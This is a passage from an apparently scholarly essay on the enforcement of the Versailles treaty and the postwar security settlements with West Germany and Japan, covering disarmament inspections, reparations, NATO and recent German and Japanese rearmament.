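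The loss of the guarantee to France probably did more harm than the Senate's vote against the treaty, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* ranks fifth among the worst decisions in American foreign policy. Ratification alone would not have sent any soldiers to Europe. With the guarantee in force, a German government planning a revision would have had to reckon with Britain and the United States, which would have raised *q*, the probability it put on the victors stopping it. France could also have made concessions at less risk. Instead, it signed agreements with Belgium in 1920 and Poland in 1921, neither of which could take Britain's place, and tried to keep Germany weak on its own.

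### What the inspectors destroyed and what they missed

Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control supervised German disarmament, one each for the army, the navy and the air force. The articles in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* let them go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished and required Germany to supply documents and labour and pay their costs. The army commission, led by the French general Charles Nollet, had 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men, according to *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency.

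The inspectors could not punish anyone, so if a German officer turned them away, they had to appeal to the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied body in Paris that oversaw the treaty. They also started late, because the treaty came into force more than six months after the signing. By then hundreds of thousands of army weapons had reached civilians, and paramilitary groups had formed all over the country.

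Nobody had defined "war material" either. General J. H. Morgan, a British member of the commission, wondered whether it included a field kitchen. His colleague General Francis Bingham found that the machines for making sporting rifles were practically the same as those for making military rifles.

German liaison officers sometimes failed to turn up, which gave factories and barracks an excuse to keep the inspectors out. Morgan's *Disarming Germany* (Patea & Waverley Press, 1925) describes narrow escapes from revolver shots and a barracks where soldiers threw hot soup. Bingham, who had seen crowds stone Allied vehicles in 1922, still thought the work as a whole had gone smoothly.

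Germany's early disarmament was extensive. In July 1922 a War Office minister told the House of Commons that Germany had surrendered 33,484 guns and barrels, 87,377 machine guns, almost 4.4 million rifles and carbines, and 14,731 aircraft (Hansard, 1922). The Allies had confirmed the destruction of nearly all of them. The commission believed that extremists had hidden only a negligible number of weapons. The German army was down to 100,000 men by August 1921.

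The German army did much of its forbidden work abroad, where the inspectors had no right to go. It was in touch with Soviet representatives by 1921, and in March 1922 it signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers to build planes in the Soviet Union. It later trained pilots at Lipetsk and tank crews near Kazan. The navy subsidized a design office in The Hague to keep up German knowledge of submarines, though this subsidy may not have broken the treaty. At home, General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, spread the work of the banned General Staff among offices with other names.

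Seeckt wrote in September 1922 that the government must have no official knowledge of the dealings with Moscow. But Burns and Urquidi report later research which found that leading ministers in every cabinet of the 1920s knew at least roughly what the army was doing, and that some helped.

Burns and Urquidi conclude from captured German documents that no important violation escaped the inspectors. This is hard to reconcile with their own account, in which the Soviet dealings became public only in 1926. They also concede that people who break treaties may not record everything. They argue more convincingly that secret rearmament added little to German strength before 1933, compared with what Seeckt achieved legally by choosing his few soldiers carefully and training them as the core of a larger army, a form of preparation that inspectors could not undo.

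### Sanctions and the Ruhr

Whenever Germany missed a deadline, the Allies argued over whether it had been unable or unwilling to comply. In April 1920 German troops entered the demilitarized zone to put down a rising in the Ruhr. France responded by occupying Frankfurt and four other towns, and Britain and Italy dissociated themselves from the occupation. At a conference in San Remo later that month, the British and Italian prime ministers, David Lloyd George and Francesco Nitti, said they believed in the German government's good faith. The French premier, Alexandre Millerand, said that the Germans "had constantly told lies and cheated and haggled".

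The Allies usually settled such disputes by changing the wording. In June 1920, at Lloyd George's request, they replaced "bad faith" with "lack of goodwill" in a statement on German disarmament. In January 1921 they could not agree to officially threaten Germany with occupation of the Ruhr, so they decided to leak the threat to the press.

If Fearon is right, even certainty that the German government was sincere would not have settled the matter, because that government could not bind a later and stronger one. But the Allies' quarrel gave Germans good reason to doubt that they would act together.

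When the Allies did act together, Germany gave way. In May 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, and Germany accepted their demands. By autumn it had carried out most of the disarmament terms, although police units, paramilitary groups and arms factories remained in dispute.

In January 1923, after the Reparation Commission found Germany in default on deliveries of timber and coal, France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr without Britain. The German government called for passive resistance and printed money to support the strikers, which helped destroy the currency. Chancellor Gustav Stresemann called off the resistance in September.

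France had shown that it could compel a defiant German government, but the effort had strained France too much to repeat. Inspectors made only three visits in 1923, because the Germans would not admit French or Belgian officers and the British refused to go without them. The French premier, Raymond Poincaré, lost the election of May 1924. His successor, Édouard Herriot, accepted the Dawes Plan, an internationally negotiated schedule for reparations, and new rules that made it much harder for France to impose sanctions alone. The last French troops left the Ruhr in August 1925.

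### Locarno and the end of inspection

Inspection resumed in September 1924, with almost 800 visits in six weeks. The inspectors found that the General Staff existed under another name, that the army was training short-term recruits and that the police were still organized on military lines. The Allies therefore refused to leave the northern zone of the Rhineland, around Cologne, on 10 January 1925, the date set by the treaty.

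Germany badly wanted them to leave, and their refusal slowly got results. According to *Germany's Rifle Stores*, a newspaper report of July 1925, the commission complained that Germany had corrected almost none of the faults of 1922 and that Krupp, the country's leading arms maker, had done nothing about its forbidden machinery. In October Krupp began demolishing its great gun plants. Three days later Germany sent the Allies a list of the demands it had met and those it would meet by mid-November.

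Stresemann, by now foreign minister, had meanwhile proposed the agreement that became the Locarno treaty. Germany, France and Belgium promised to respect their common borders and the demilitarized Rhineland. Britain and Italy promised to help the victim of an attack or of a flagrant breach of the demilitarized zone. Because Britain had promised to help either France or Germany if the other attacked, it could hardly draw up military plans with either. In the east, Germany agreed to arbitration with Poland and Czechoslovakia but would not guarantee their borders.

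After Locarno, the Allies gave up the pressure that had been working. They left the Cologne zone at the end of January 1926, although Germany had not resolved their complaints about the General Staff, the police and secret military associations. That year the inspectors found more short-term enlistments and arms exports, and new fortifications in the east. In early December the *Manchester Guardian* reported the German army's dealings with the Soviet Union. A few days later the Allies still agreed to withdraw the inspectors' commission, which closed on 31 January 1927. The Allies had demanded that Germany demolish 88 of the fortifications and Germany had offered 20; they settled on 28.

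Anthony Eden, then a junior Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the commission's final report had gone to the League in July 1927 (Hansard, 1933). It stayed in the archives in Geneva, and a Belgian senator made parts of it public only in November 1933, nine months after Hitler became chancellor. The press account *Germany's Obligations* describes hidden arms, military training for young people and an army organized like that of a great power.

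The League took over responsibility for inspections in Germany but never carried one out. In 1928 Marshal Foch complained that a German general and two officers had attended a ski championship in the demilitarized Black Forest. The British replied that the Conference of Ambassadors no longer had jurisdiction.

Burns and Urquidi, writing in 1968, saw no acceleration in Germany's illegal rearmament after the inspectors left. That judgement now looks generous, because in 1928 the German cabinet approved a secret programme to equip sixteen divisions, six more than the treaty allowed. But these were still plans for an emergency army, far smaller than the one Hitler began building in 1933.

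### Open revision, 1935–1936

Germany revealed its new air force on 9 March 1935 and restored conscription a week later. Britain, France and Italy jointly condemned the breach at Stresa in April. But in June Britain, without French consent, signed a naval agreement with Germany that in effect cancelled the naval clauses of Versailles and allowed the German fleet to grow to 35 percent of the size of the British one. In October Italy invaded Ethiopia, and the quarrel over League sanctions broke up what remained of the Stresa front.

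Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in March 1936 and offered new non-aggression pacts on the same day. The French army had no force ready for a quick, limited advance, and its commander, General Maurice Gamelin, wanted a large mobilization first. His staff greatly overestimated German strength by counting police and Nazi party formations as soldiers. Few people in Britain saw a reason to risk war over German troops moving into German territory.

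Some of this fits another part of Fearon's article, in which states exaggerate their strength to get a better bargain and opponents cannot easily check. His inequality fits less well. It implies that France should have been readier to fight in 1935 or 1936 than at any time since 1919, because German power was no longer growing only a little each year. France's fear of the cost, its bad intelligence and its unwillingness to act without Britain seem to explain its restraint better than a calm calculation about future bargaining does.

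Military control of the Rhineland also gave Germany more bargaining power in later disputes. Powell (2006) groups disputes over things that alter later bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia at the Munich conference of 1938, with preventive wars. An undefended Rhineland had left the Ruhr open to a French advance. Once Germany could fortify the Rhineland, France could no longer easily threaten Germany from the west to protect Poland or Czechoslovakia. The Allies' failure to act in March 1936 therefore made later breaches militarily safer for Germany, apart from what it taught Hitler about the Allies' resolve.

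### Why Versailles failed

John Maynard Keynes resigned from the British delegation in Paris and argued in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919) that the terms were too harsh and would ruin Germany and much of Europe, above all through reparations. Michael Howard makes a similar case on political grounds in his preface to Murray and Lacey's *The Making of Peace* (2009). He compares Versailles with the terms that the Duke of Bedford warned Britain against imposing on France in 1763, because France would break them as soon as it had recovered. Howard adds that the more democratic the defeated states were, the more they resented the terms.

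Jacques Bainville, a French royalist writer, argued in 1920 that the peace was too mild for its severity, because it gave Germans grievances but left them united, next to weak new states in the east. Sally Marks and several other historians have argued since the 1970s that Germany could have lived with the treaty, and that it failed because the victors did not enforce it. Patrick Cohrs and Zara Steiner argue that statesmen in the later 1920s were building a workable order, which the Depression then destroyed.

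These diagnoses imply different outcomes for 1924–29, when Germany was recovering and the Allies were easing the terms. If harshness was the problem, German hostility should have faded. If Bainville was right, Germany should have used its recovery to ask for more concessions, whoever governed it. If Marks was right, compliance should have risen and fallen with Allied pressure. And if the Depression was to blame, cooperation should have lasted until it began.

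German voters became more moderate between 1924 and 1928. The Nazis and their allies won 6.5 percent of the vote in May 1924, but the Nazis alone won only 2.6 percent in 1928. The conservative German National People's Party, which had campaigned on the stab-in-the-back legend, fell from 20.5 percent in December 1924 to 14.2 percent in 1928. This supports Keynes up to a point. But the Allies kept easing the terms, lowering reparations under the Young Plan of 1929 and leaving the Rhineland early, and the Nazis still won 18 percent in September 1930. The Depression explains that rise much better than the treaty does.

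But prosperity did not end the wish for revision, and on this point Bainville's prediction holds up well. In September 1925 Stresemann wrote to the former crown prince that he aimed to recover Danzig and the Polish Corridor, the strip of land that gave Poland access to the sea. He may have been telling a royalist what he wanted to hear, but no government of the republic accepted the eastern border. Schmitt, who grew up in Germany in those years, writes that the republic's "cold war against Poland continued unabated" even after it had accepted the borders in the west. The secret armament programme of 1928 came from a cabinet led by a Social Democrat, in a good year for the economy.

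Germany complied faster in 1921, when the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, and in 1925, when they refused to leave Cologne. It complied more slowly in 1926, after they had left Cologne. Marks is right that pressure worked, but there is little sign that it changed what German governments wanted, so the Allies would have had to keep it up for as long as Germany remained strong enough to matter.

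The most plausible account combines Bainville's argument with the effects of the Depression. Nearly every German government wanted to revise the treaty. Stresemann's cooperation was partly a way of doing so, and it succeeded in getting Allied troops out of Cologne and then the whole Rhineland. The Depression brought to power men who preferred force. Without it, Germany might have kept pressing Poland by diplomatic and economic means for many years. It is harder to say whether cooperation would have lasted once the Allies had nothing left to concede in the west, because the Depression had already begun when their last troops left in June 1930.

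## Security guarantees and the Soviet threat after 1945

In 1919 the United States signed a treaty promising to defend France but never ratified it. In the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 it made a looser promise to France and ten other countries, and this time it also sent an army to Europe. By the mid-1950s it was protecting West Germany and Japan too. The peacemakers of 1919 had offered Germany no such protection, and the Locarno treaty, which did cover Germany, was not backed by military plans.

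The American troops stationed in Germany and Japan under the security guarantee protected both countries from the Soviet Union, so neither had to rebuild the large independent forces it had once relied on. The troops also reassured the neighbours Germany and Japan had invaded. Lord Ismay, NATO's first secretary general, said the alliance was there to keep the "Russians out, the Germans down, and the Americans in", a remark Deudney and Ikenberry quote in *The nature and sources of liberal international order* (1999). Ninkovich's *The United States and the German Question, 1949-1968* discusses this policy of holding off both the Soviet Union and German nationalism as "double containment".

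### A loose promise and an army

The North Atlantic Treaty of 4 April 1949 treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. But Article 5 commits each member only to "such action as it deems necessary", which need not include force. Trachtenberg (2024), in *Is There Life After NATO?*, traces this wording to Woodrow Wilson's defeat in the Senate. American officials believed that senators would ratify only a promise that left the decision about war in American hands. Robert Lovett, who had helped negotiate the treaty, told senators that the United States would not have to answer an attack on London as it would an attack on one of its own cities. John Foster Dulles, later secretary of state, said that a president who tried to drive half a million Soviet troops out of Norway "ought to have his head examined".

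On paper, the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 gave France less than Wilson had offered it in 1919. But American troops in Europe made the guarantee stronger, because a Soviet attack that killed thousands of them on the first day would leave a president little choice but to fight. Stationing a large force there was not part of the original plan. When senators asked Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, whether the treaty meant keeping substantial forces in Europe more or less permanently, he answered with a "clear and absolute 'No'". The Truman administration decided to send them only at the end of 1950, after the Korean War had begun, and even then it meant them to be temporary. Dwight Eisenhower, the first NATO commander, said in 1951 that the whole project would have failed if American troops had to stay more than ten years, according to the German Marshall Fund's *NATO’s Obsolescence Never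 Happened*. About a quarter of a million American troops were in West Germany for most of the next four decades.

### German soldiers inside the alliance

In September 1950 Acheson told Britain and France that the United States would send no substantial forces to Europe unless they immediately agreed to let West Germany rearm. Creswell and Trachtenberg (2003), in *France and the German Question, 1945–1955*, use the archives to argue that French leaders accepted German rearmament in principle and mostly objected to the timing. Historians had long described the French as resisting fiercely until the Americans wore them down. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, told Acheson in private that he was not opposed, but he wanted to keep any agreement secret because only a minority in France yet understood why the West needed German soldiers.

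French officials took much the same line among themselves as they did with Americans, to whom they had an obvious reason to sound agreeable. Jules Moch, the cabinet minister most hostile to rearmament, argued in an internal meeting that December that the mistake would be to arm the Germans before western forces were ready. He and his colleagues worried that the Soviet Union, which had just declared that it would not tolerate a West German army, might attack first.

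In Creswell and Trachtenberg's reconstruction, the French reasoning started from the division of Germany. With a Soviet army in the eastern half, the western half would depend on the western powers for protection. Those powers wanted to keep Europe as it was, so a Germany that depended on them could not try to change it. As long as Soviet troops stayed in the east, American troops would stay in the west, where they protected France from both the Germans and the Russians. France could therefore be generous to West Germany. A French Foreign Ministry official noted in 1947 that simply keeping Germany down would not stop it from "flirting with the Russians", which is what the German army had done in the 1920s.

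The Western allies took four years to agree on how to rearm West Germany. France proposed a European army that would absorb the German units, but the French parliament rejected the plan in August 1954. Within two months, governments meeting in London and Paris agreed on a looser arrangement, in which West Germany would have a national army that served inside NATO. The Western European Union, an older pact expanded to include West Germany, would monitor limits on West German weapons, and Britain would keep four divisions on the continent. West Germany also gave up the right to make nuclear weapons on its own territory. This gave Pierre Mendès France, the French premier, the "little box within the big NATO box" he had wanted. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, thought the arrangement makeshift but accepted it because he saw no alternative.

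West Germany took part in these conferences and could offer the allies soldiers. In 1950 French officials had feared that the Germans would set conditions once the allies asked them for troops. The Germans did, and this probably helped the settlement. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer could show voters that he was getting an end to the occupation in exchange for an army that the occupiers wanted anyway. No German minister in the 1920s had been able to win so large a concession in return for compliance.

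### Two treaties with Japan

Japan dealt with the United States alone and got worse terms at first. On 8 September 1951, hours after signing the peace treaty in San Francisco, Prime Minister Yoshida Shigeru signed a security treaty that let American forces stay in Japan. The United States could use these forces to defend Japan but did not have to. At the Japanese government's request, it could also use them against riots instigated by a foreign power. The treaty had no fixed end date, and Japan could not offer bases to any other country without American consent. Yoshida could hardly refuse, because everyone involved understood that Japan would not regain its independence without the security treaty.

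Other countries in the Pacific wanted protection from Japan. The Philippines signed a defence treaty with the United States on 30 August 1951, and Australia and New Zealand signed another on 1 September. These treaties made it easier for them to accept a peace treaty with Japan that they thought too mild. Edelstein similarly thinks Japan's neighbours welcomed the occupation because it brought Japanese militarism under control. The American guarantee to Japan also made Article 9 of its constitution workable, since a country that renounces war needs another country to deter attacks on it.

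In January 1960 Prime Minister Kishi Nobusuke signed a security treaty with the United States that was better for Japan than the 1951 one. It committed the United States to act if anyone attacked territory under Japanese administration, and it dropped the clause that let American forces help put down riots in Japan at the Japanese government's request. The Americans promised to consult Japan before using their bases there for combat elsewhere. After ten years, either side could leave by giving one year's notice.

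The improved treaty provoked the biggest protests in Japan's postwar history. Opponents feared that the bases would draw Japan into an American war, and many distrusted Kishi, who had served in the wartime cabinet. In May police carried Socialist members out of parliament so that the lower house could vote. A student died in the demonstrations in June, and Eisenhower cancelled a visit. Kishi resigned, but his party won the election that November. Since 1970 any Japanese government could have ended the treaty with a year's notice, and none has done so. Okinawans have had much less say, although most of the land American forces use in Japan is on their islands and several of their elected governors have campaigned against the bases.

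### Why the Americans stayed in Europe

When Eisenhower became president in 1953, he still wanted to bring American troops home. He hoped that western Europe would become a "third great power bloc", and he had written in 1951 that the United States could not be "a modern Rome guarding the far frontiers with our legions". Trachtenberg explains why this plan failed. The European states were not going to merge, so a Europe that could face the Soviet Union by itself would have needed a West Germany with nuclear weapons. Eisenhower was prepared to accept that, but in Trachtenberg's account the prospect alarmed Soviet leaders so much that they provoked the Berlin crisis that began in November 1958.

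After he took office in 1961, John F. Kennedy concluded instead that a deal with Moscow over Berlin required a Germany without nuclear weapons, which Americans would have to protect more or less permanently. Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* also centres on the German nuclear question and argues that the Cold War became fairly stable only once the powers had resolved it.

If this is right, the settlement with West Germany was still unfinished in 1955, and Washington had to enforce part of it as late as 1963. That January, Adenauer signed a friendship treaty with Charles de Gaulle. American leaders saw it as the start of a bloc against them and told the Germans that continued protection depended on a change of course. West Germany added a statement of loyalty to the Atlantic alliance to the treaty and signed the ban on nuclear tests, and by October Adenauer had left office.

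Trachtenberg may overstate the effect of American pressure. Adenauer was 87 and had already promised to retire before the next election. Much of his party and nearly all of the opposition valued ties with the United States more than ties with France, so the statement of loyalty passed easily. Adenauer lost support at home in 1963 by annoying the United States, whereas German ministers in the 1920s had lost it by giving way to the victors.

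*Stuck Onshore* (2024) offers a different explanation of why the troops stayed, starting from West Germany's exposed position. A country that decides to arm needs years to turn money and factories into divisions, and a stronger neighbour has a reason to strike before they are ready. France had faced this commitment problem with Germany after 1919, but now the Soviet Union was the power that feared a German recovery. Allies further back would be next if the exposed country fell, so they try to slow its armament and keep the distant protector in place. The protector would like to save money, but it stays because it would rather pay than lose the region.

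This fits the French fears of 1950 well, and American intelligence officers shared those fears, but it fits the next few years less well. By 1954 Mendès France was speeding up German rearmament. When West Germany began to rearm in 1955, the Soviet Union responded by forming the Warsaw Pact, and then opened diplomatic relations with Bonn. The presence of American troops may have kept the Soviet reaction mild. Soviet leaders knew that German divisions under an American commander could not attack anyone on Bonn's orders alone.

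### Semi-sovereign states

Deudney and Ikenberry describe postwar Germany and Japan as "semi-sovereign". Both had full legal sovereignty, but they gained it only because they were willing to give up much of what great powers normally do with it. Their constitutions confined them to defence, and their forces operated within arrangements shared with other states. Deudney and Ikenberry see this as a case of "co-binding", in which states lock one another into joint institutions so that none needs to arm against the rest.

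In NATO, co-binding meant joint planning and a common command. West Germany assigned almost all of its combat units to the alliance and had no general staff to lead them in war. A government in Bonn that wanted to reopen the settlement by force would first have had to build a separate chain of command, in view of allied officers working in the same headquarters. NATO's planners routinely received information that the inspectors of the 1920s had needed to search barracks to find.

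The institutions also constrained the United States, though less tightly. Deudney and Ikenberry emphasize how open American government is. Allies could see decisions coming and lobby against them, as Japanese companies did heavily over trade. Deudney and Ikenberry suggest that this access made it easier for Japan to accept its subordinate position. Their point is reasonable, although lobbying gave Japan less influence than a vote in Washington would have.

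West Germany joined several multilateral organisations, while Japan was bound to the United States alone. Deudney and Ikenberry think this is why West Germany could rearm further than Japan without alarming anyone. By the 1980s Japan had about 240,000 soldiers, half as many as West Germany, despite having twice the population. Geography must explain some of the gap, because a country with Soviet tank divisions on its border needs a bigger army than a group of islands.

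They also write that Germany and Japan gave up nuclear weapons voluntarily. That is hard to reconcile with Trachtenberg, who says that Washington more or less forced West Germany to accept its non-nuclear status in 1963. The two claims conflict less if they refer to different dates. West Germany was plainly under pressure in 1963, but by 1990, when Germany repeated the promise, hardly anyone in German politics wanted a different one. Non-nuclear status had largely taken root by then, though the promise was also one of the conditions of unification.

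### How much was fear of the Soviet Union?

The settlements took root during the Cold War, so a sceptic could say that the institutions hardly mattered. On this view, West Germans and Japanese kept to the settlements because they feared the Soviet Union, and they would have tolerated almost any protector.

There is good evidence that fear of the Soviet Union made Germans more willing to accept the American occupation. Edelstein finds that occupations tend to succeed where both sides fear the same outside enemy. He quotes John McCloy, the American high commissioner in West Germany from 1949 to 1952, who remembered that the Americans "could do no wrong" in Berlin, where Soviet troops were closest, whereas people in the American zone often found fault with them. McCloy was looking back after many years, and Berliners were also grateful to the Americans for helping to feed the city by air during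 the blockade of 1948–49, though the Soviet Union had imposed that blockade.

His remark also contains some evidence against the sceptic. In the parts of the zone farther from Soviet troops, people felt less threatened, but they did little more than complain about the Americans. If fear alone had kept them in line, one would expect more trouble there.

Yoshida had little enthusiasm for the American reforms in Japan. He still wrote in his memoirs that the Japanese should be grateful to General MacArthur for keeping Soviet forces out of Hokkaido, the northernmost main island, which would otherwise have become "another East Germany or North Korea". Edelstein doubts that the gratitude was deserved, because Stalin seems to have left Japan to the Americans and concentrated on Europe. But Yoshida's fear had some basis, since Stalin asked Harry Truman for the northern half of Hokkaido in August 1945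 and called off the landing only after Truman refused. Yoshida's memoirs are less reliable as evidence because he had signed the treaty of 1951 and was defending it. The protesters of 1960 feared the alliance more than they feared the Soviet Union, but Japan kept the settlement.

Fear of the Soviet Union also does not explain on its own why West Germany sided with the western allies. In March 1952 Stalin proposed a united Germany with its own army, on condition that it join no alliance. Historians still disagree about whether he meant it, but a West German government concerned only with safety might at least have tried to find out. Adenauer instead urged the allies to refuse. In the 1920s, Germany had responded to a communist power in the east by secretly cooperating with it. The Soviet Union was weaker then, and Poland lay in between, but the larger difference was that nobody in the west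 was offering Germany anything better.

Deudney and Ikenberry argue that the western order began before the Cold War and was partly independent of it. That is truer of trade and finance than of defence. In February 1945 Franklin Roosevelt told Stalin that American troops would probably leave Europe within two years, and it is hard to imagine the Senate ratifying the North Atlantic Treaty without a Soviet threat. Fear of the Soviet Union does much more to explain why the United States gave security guarantees than why Germany and Japan kept to the settlement afterwards.

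### After the threat had gone

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and the last Russian troops left Germany in August 1994. Joffe, in *Is There Life After Victory?*, notes that alliances usually break up after they win. The league against Napoleon had broken up by 1822, and the one against imperial Germany had ended by 1920. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the balance of power, expected the same to happen to the American-led alliance. In his theory, weaker states fear the strongest state and band together against it, and after 1991 the strongest was the United States.

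The compliance condition introduced earlier makes the sceptic's prediction more precise. Suppose that West Germany valued the settlement at 70, of which 30 came from protection against the Soviet Union. Once the threat disappears, the value falls to 40, and the probability of failure needed to deter an attempt at revision doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, as in the earlier example. Sending the American troops home would have been one such revision, and the chance that anyone would have prevented it was close to zero. American troops had left France after de Gaulle told them to go in 1966, and they left the Philippines in 1992 after the Philippine Senate voted against a new agreement on the bases.

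Germany and Japan did not ask American forces to leave after the Cold War. American forces in Europe fell from more than 300,000 to about 100,000 during the 1990s because Washington wanted to save money. Germany cut its own forces too, to well below the ceiling of 370,000 it had accepted in 1990, and by the 2010s it was spending little more than 1 percent of its national income on them. Japan and the United States reaffirmed their alliance in 1996. Ikenberry (2001), in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, found it remarkable that a decade after the fall of the Berlin Wall, the world's second and third largest economies still relied on American protection and hosted American soldiers.

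According to Ikenberry, Waltz answered that balances of power always return eventually but that nobody can say when, which makes his prediction hard to refute. Deudney and Ikenberry had made a prediction in 1999 that was easier to test. They wrote that if Germany and Japan became ordinary great powers again, the western order would probably not last, and that if it did, their own theory would be in doubt. For more than twenty years afterward, neither country became an ordinary great power again.

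So fear of the Soviet Union can't have been the whole explanation, at least for Germany. Japan is a weaker test, because North Korea fired a missile over it in 1998 and China was growing stronger. Both countries also kept the guarantee, which still insured them against future threats at little expense. The 1990s therefore show that the settlement could survive without the threat that had produced the guarantee, but not that it could survive without the guarantee itself. Ikenberry distinguishes several ways in which a dominant state can hold an order together, one of which is to provide services that weaker states value. Such an order rests on self-interest and should weaken when the services do.

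### Doubts about the guarantor, 2025–26

In February 2024 Donald Trump told a campaign rally that he had once warned an allied leader he would not protect countries that spent too little on defence, and would encourage Russia to do what it wanted to them. Trachtenberg points out that American presidents had often made similar threats. Dulles warned the French of an "agonizing reappraisal" in 1953, and in 1974 Henry Kissinger told officials to stop reassuring Europeans about the nuclear guarantee. But those threats were meant to win particular concessions, and everyone knew that the United States had strong reasons of its own to keep the Soviet Union out of western Europe. Those reasons are weaker now, so a threat to leave is easier to believe.

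Trump returned to office in January 2025. In March he complained that the United States had to protect Japan while Japan did not have to protect the United States. In June, on his way to a NATO summit, he said that his commitment to Article 5 depended on the definition of that article.

Germany had already begun to act on its doubts. On the night he won the February 2025 election, Friedrich Merz said his first priority was to strengthen Europe until it could become independent of the United States. In March parliament amended the Basic Law to exempt most defence spending from its borrowing limits. That spring Germany set up an armoured brigade in Lithuania, its first permanent deployment of that size abroad since 1945. In December parliament passed a law on military service, as part of a plan to expand the forces from about 180,000 soldiers to 260,000 by 2035.

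In 2022 Japan decided to raise defence spending to 2 percent of national income by 2027 and to buy missiles that could reach bases in other countries. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's growing power influenced that decision more than any doubt about American protection. After Takaichi Sanae became prime minister in October 2025, her government brought the spending target forward by two years.

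In 1925 the inspectors would have called nearly all of this a violation. But 260,000 soldiers is far below the ceiling set in 1990, and the brigade in Lithuania is there because Lithuania wanted it and serves under NATO. Germany has made no official demand for the lands beyond the Oder and Neisse as it rearms, whereas the generals of the 1920s had that kind of demand in mind when they planned a larger army. Merz proposed talks with France and Britain about extending their nuclear protection to Germany alongside America's, and did not ask for a German bomb. In Japan, an official in the prime minister's office told reporters in December 2025 that the country should have nuclear weapons, and the government replied that its policy against them had not changed.

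Most of Germany's neighbours have welcomed a bigger German army because it would help to defend them. China, by contrast, accused Japan of reviving militarism in November 2025, after Prime Minister Takaichi said that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. China has its own reasons for making that accusation, but Japan also has no equivalent of NATO's joint headquarters in which it could reassure its former victims. If American forces left, the reassurance they give Japan's neighbours would be harder to replace than their ships.

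Doubts about the guarantee have therefore loosened one part of the settlement, the restraint on German and Japanese military power, but have not so far affected the borders or the commitment to allies. This is what one would expect if the restraint had always depended on American protection, while Germans and Japanese had come to want the rest for themselves. The evidence is still thin. Tens of thousands of American troops remained in each country at the end of 2025, and both governments were working hard to keep them. Alternative for Germany, the second-largest party in the German parliament, wants much closer relations with Russia and might make different choices. Since 1945 both countries have had an American guarantee and faced a threat, which lessened for a time and has now returned while the guarantee is in doubt. It is not yet known how either country would act with neither a guarantee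 nor a threat.

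## Reparations, debt and economic recovery

Economic recovery is perhaps the most familiar explanation of why West Germans and Japanese came to accept the terms of 1945. By 1960 both countries were richer than they had ever been, and people with secure jobs have good reason not to challenge a settlement. But Germany also recovered between 1924 and 1929, with a great deal of American money, and its governments still wanted to revise Versailles. Recovery can therefore explain the different outcomes only if the recovery of the 1920s lacked something that the later ones had.

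### The London Schedule

On 5 May 1921 the Allies presented Germany with the London Schedule of Payments, which set its debt at 132 billion gold marks (about $33 billion), roughly two and a half times Germany's national income in 1913. The US State Department's *Schedule of payments, May 5, 1921* (1921) divides the debt into A bonds worth 12 billion marks, B bonds worth 38 billion and C bonds worth 82 billion. Germany had to pay 6 percent a year on the A and B bonds, or 3 billion marks, to cover interest and gradual repayment. The Reparation Commission, the Allied body in charge of the debt, would issue the C bonds only once Germany was paying enough to cover them too.

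Germany was to pay 2 billion marks a year plus 26 percent of the value of its exports. To cover all three series of reparations bonds (A, B and C), it would have had to pay 7.9 billion marks a year, which meant exporting almost 23 billion marks' worth of goods. In 1913 it had exported about 10 billion. *The Myths of Reparations* (Marks 1978) argues that the Allies "deliberately designed" the C bonds "to be chimerical", so that their own voters would think Germany still owed the full sum. It argues that the real demand was the 50 billion marks of A and B bonds, which was less than Germany had recently offered.

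She is right about the bonds, but the export levy was a real obligation, and it would have raised Germany's payments as its exports recovered. If German exports had returned to their 1913 level, the annual payment would have been 4.6 billion marks, about 9 percent of prewar national income. Servicing the A and B bonds would have taken only 3 billion of that, and the schedule assigned the surplus to interest on the rest of the debt.

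### What Germany paid, and with whose money

Germany paid the first billion gold marks in the summer of 1921, while Allied troops held Düsseldorf and the customs posts in the west. It then paid very little cash until late 1924, though it kept delivering some coal, timber and dyes. Sally Marks estimates that Germany paid 20.6 billion gold marks in total. Almost 8 billion of this dates from before May 1921 and was mostly credit for state property, such as railways and mines, in the lands Germany had lost.

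Marks disputes the German governments' claim that reparations caused the collapse of the currency. She points out that the mark began to fall during the war, and that inflation took off between the summer of 1921 and the end of 1922, when Germany was paying hardly anything. She also cites cabinet records showing that ministers put off tax reform and stabilization in the hope of getting reparations reduced. This evidence shows that the payments themselves did not ruin the mark. But the prospect of paying may still have done harm, since a government has little reason to balance its budget if foreigners will collect the surplus.

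After the Ruhr occupation, a committee under the American banker Charles Dawes drew up a new payment schedule. Under the Dawes Plan of 1924, Germany paid 1 billion marks in the first year, mostly out of an international loan, and the annual sum rose to 2.5 billion in the fifth. After that, it would pay an additional amount tied to an index of German prosperity. The full payment was a little over 3 percent of German national income, which was about 75 billion marks in 1928. American Foreign Relations' *Reparations From Dawes to Default* puts the burden at between 5 and 6 percent, which looks too high even for the year of the highest payment.

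The University of Wuppertal's *Reparation payments of the First World War* explains that the Dawes loan gave American banks the confidence to lend far larger sums. German companies, cities, states and churches all borrowed. Marks reports that an international committee of bankers estimated in 1931 that Germany's foreign debts had grown by 18.2 billion marks more than its foreign assets between 1924 and 1930, and that it had paid 10.3 billion in reparations over the same seven years. In an average year, about 2.6 billion marks came in and 1.5 billion, around 2 percent of national income, went to the Allies, who passed much of it on to Washington to pay their own war debts.

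Many of the lenders never got their money back. In June 1933 Hitler's government stopped payment on Germany's dollar bonds, of which $840 million was still outstanding. In *American "Reparations" to Germany* (1988), Stephen Schuker calculated that Americans had transferred to Germany, in real terms, nearly four times what West Germany later received in Marshall aid. The amount of American money alone therefore does not explain why the post-1945 settlement took root and Versailles did not.

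### Why Germany borrowed, and why the lending stopped

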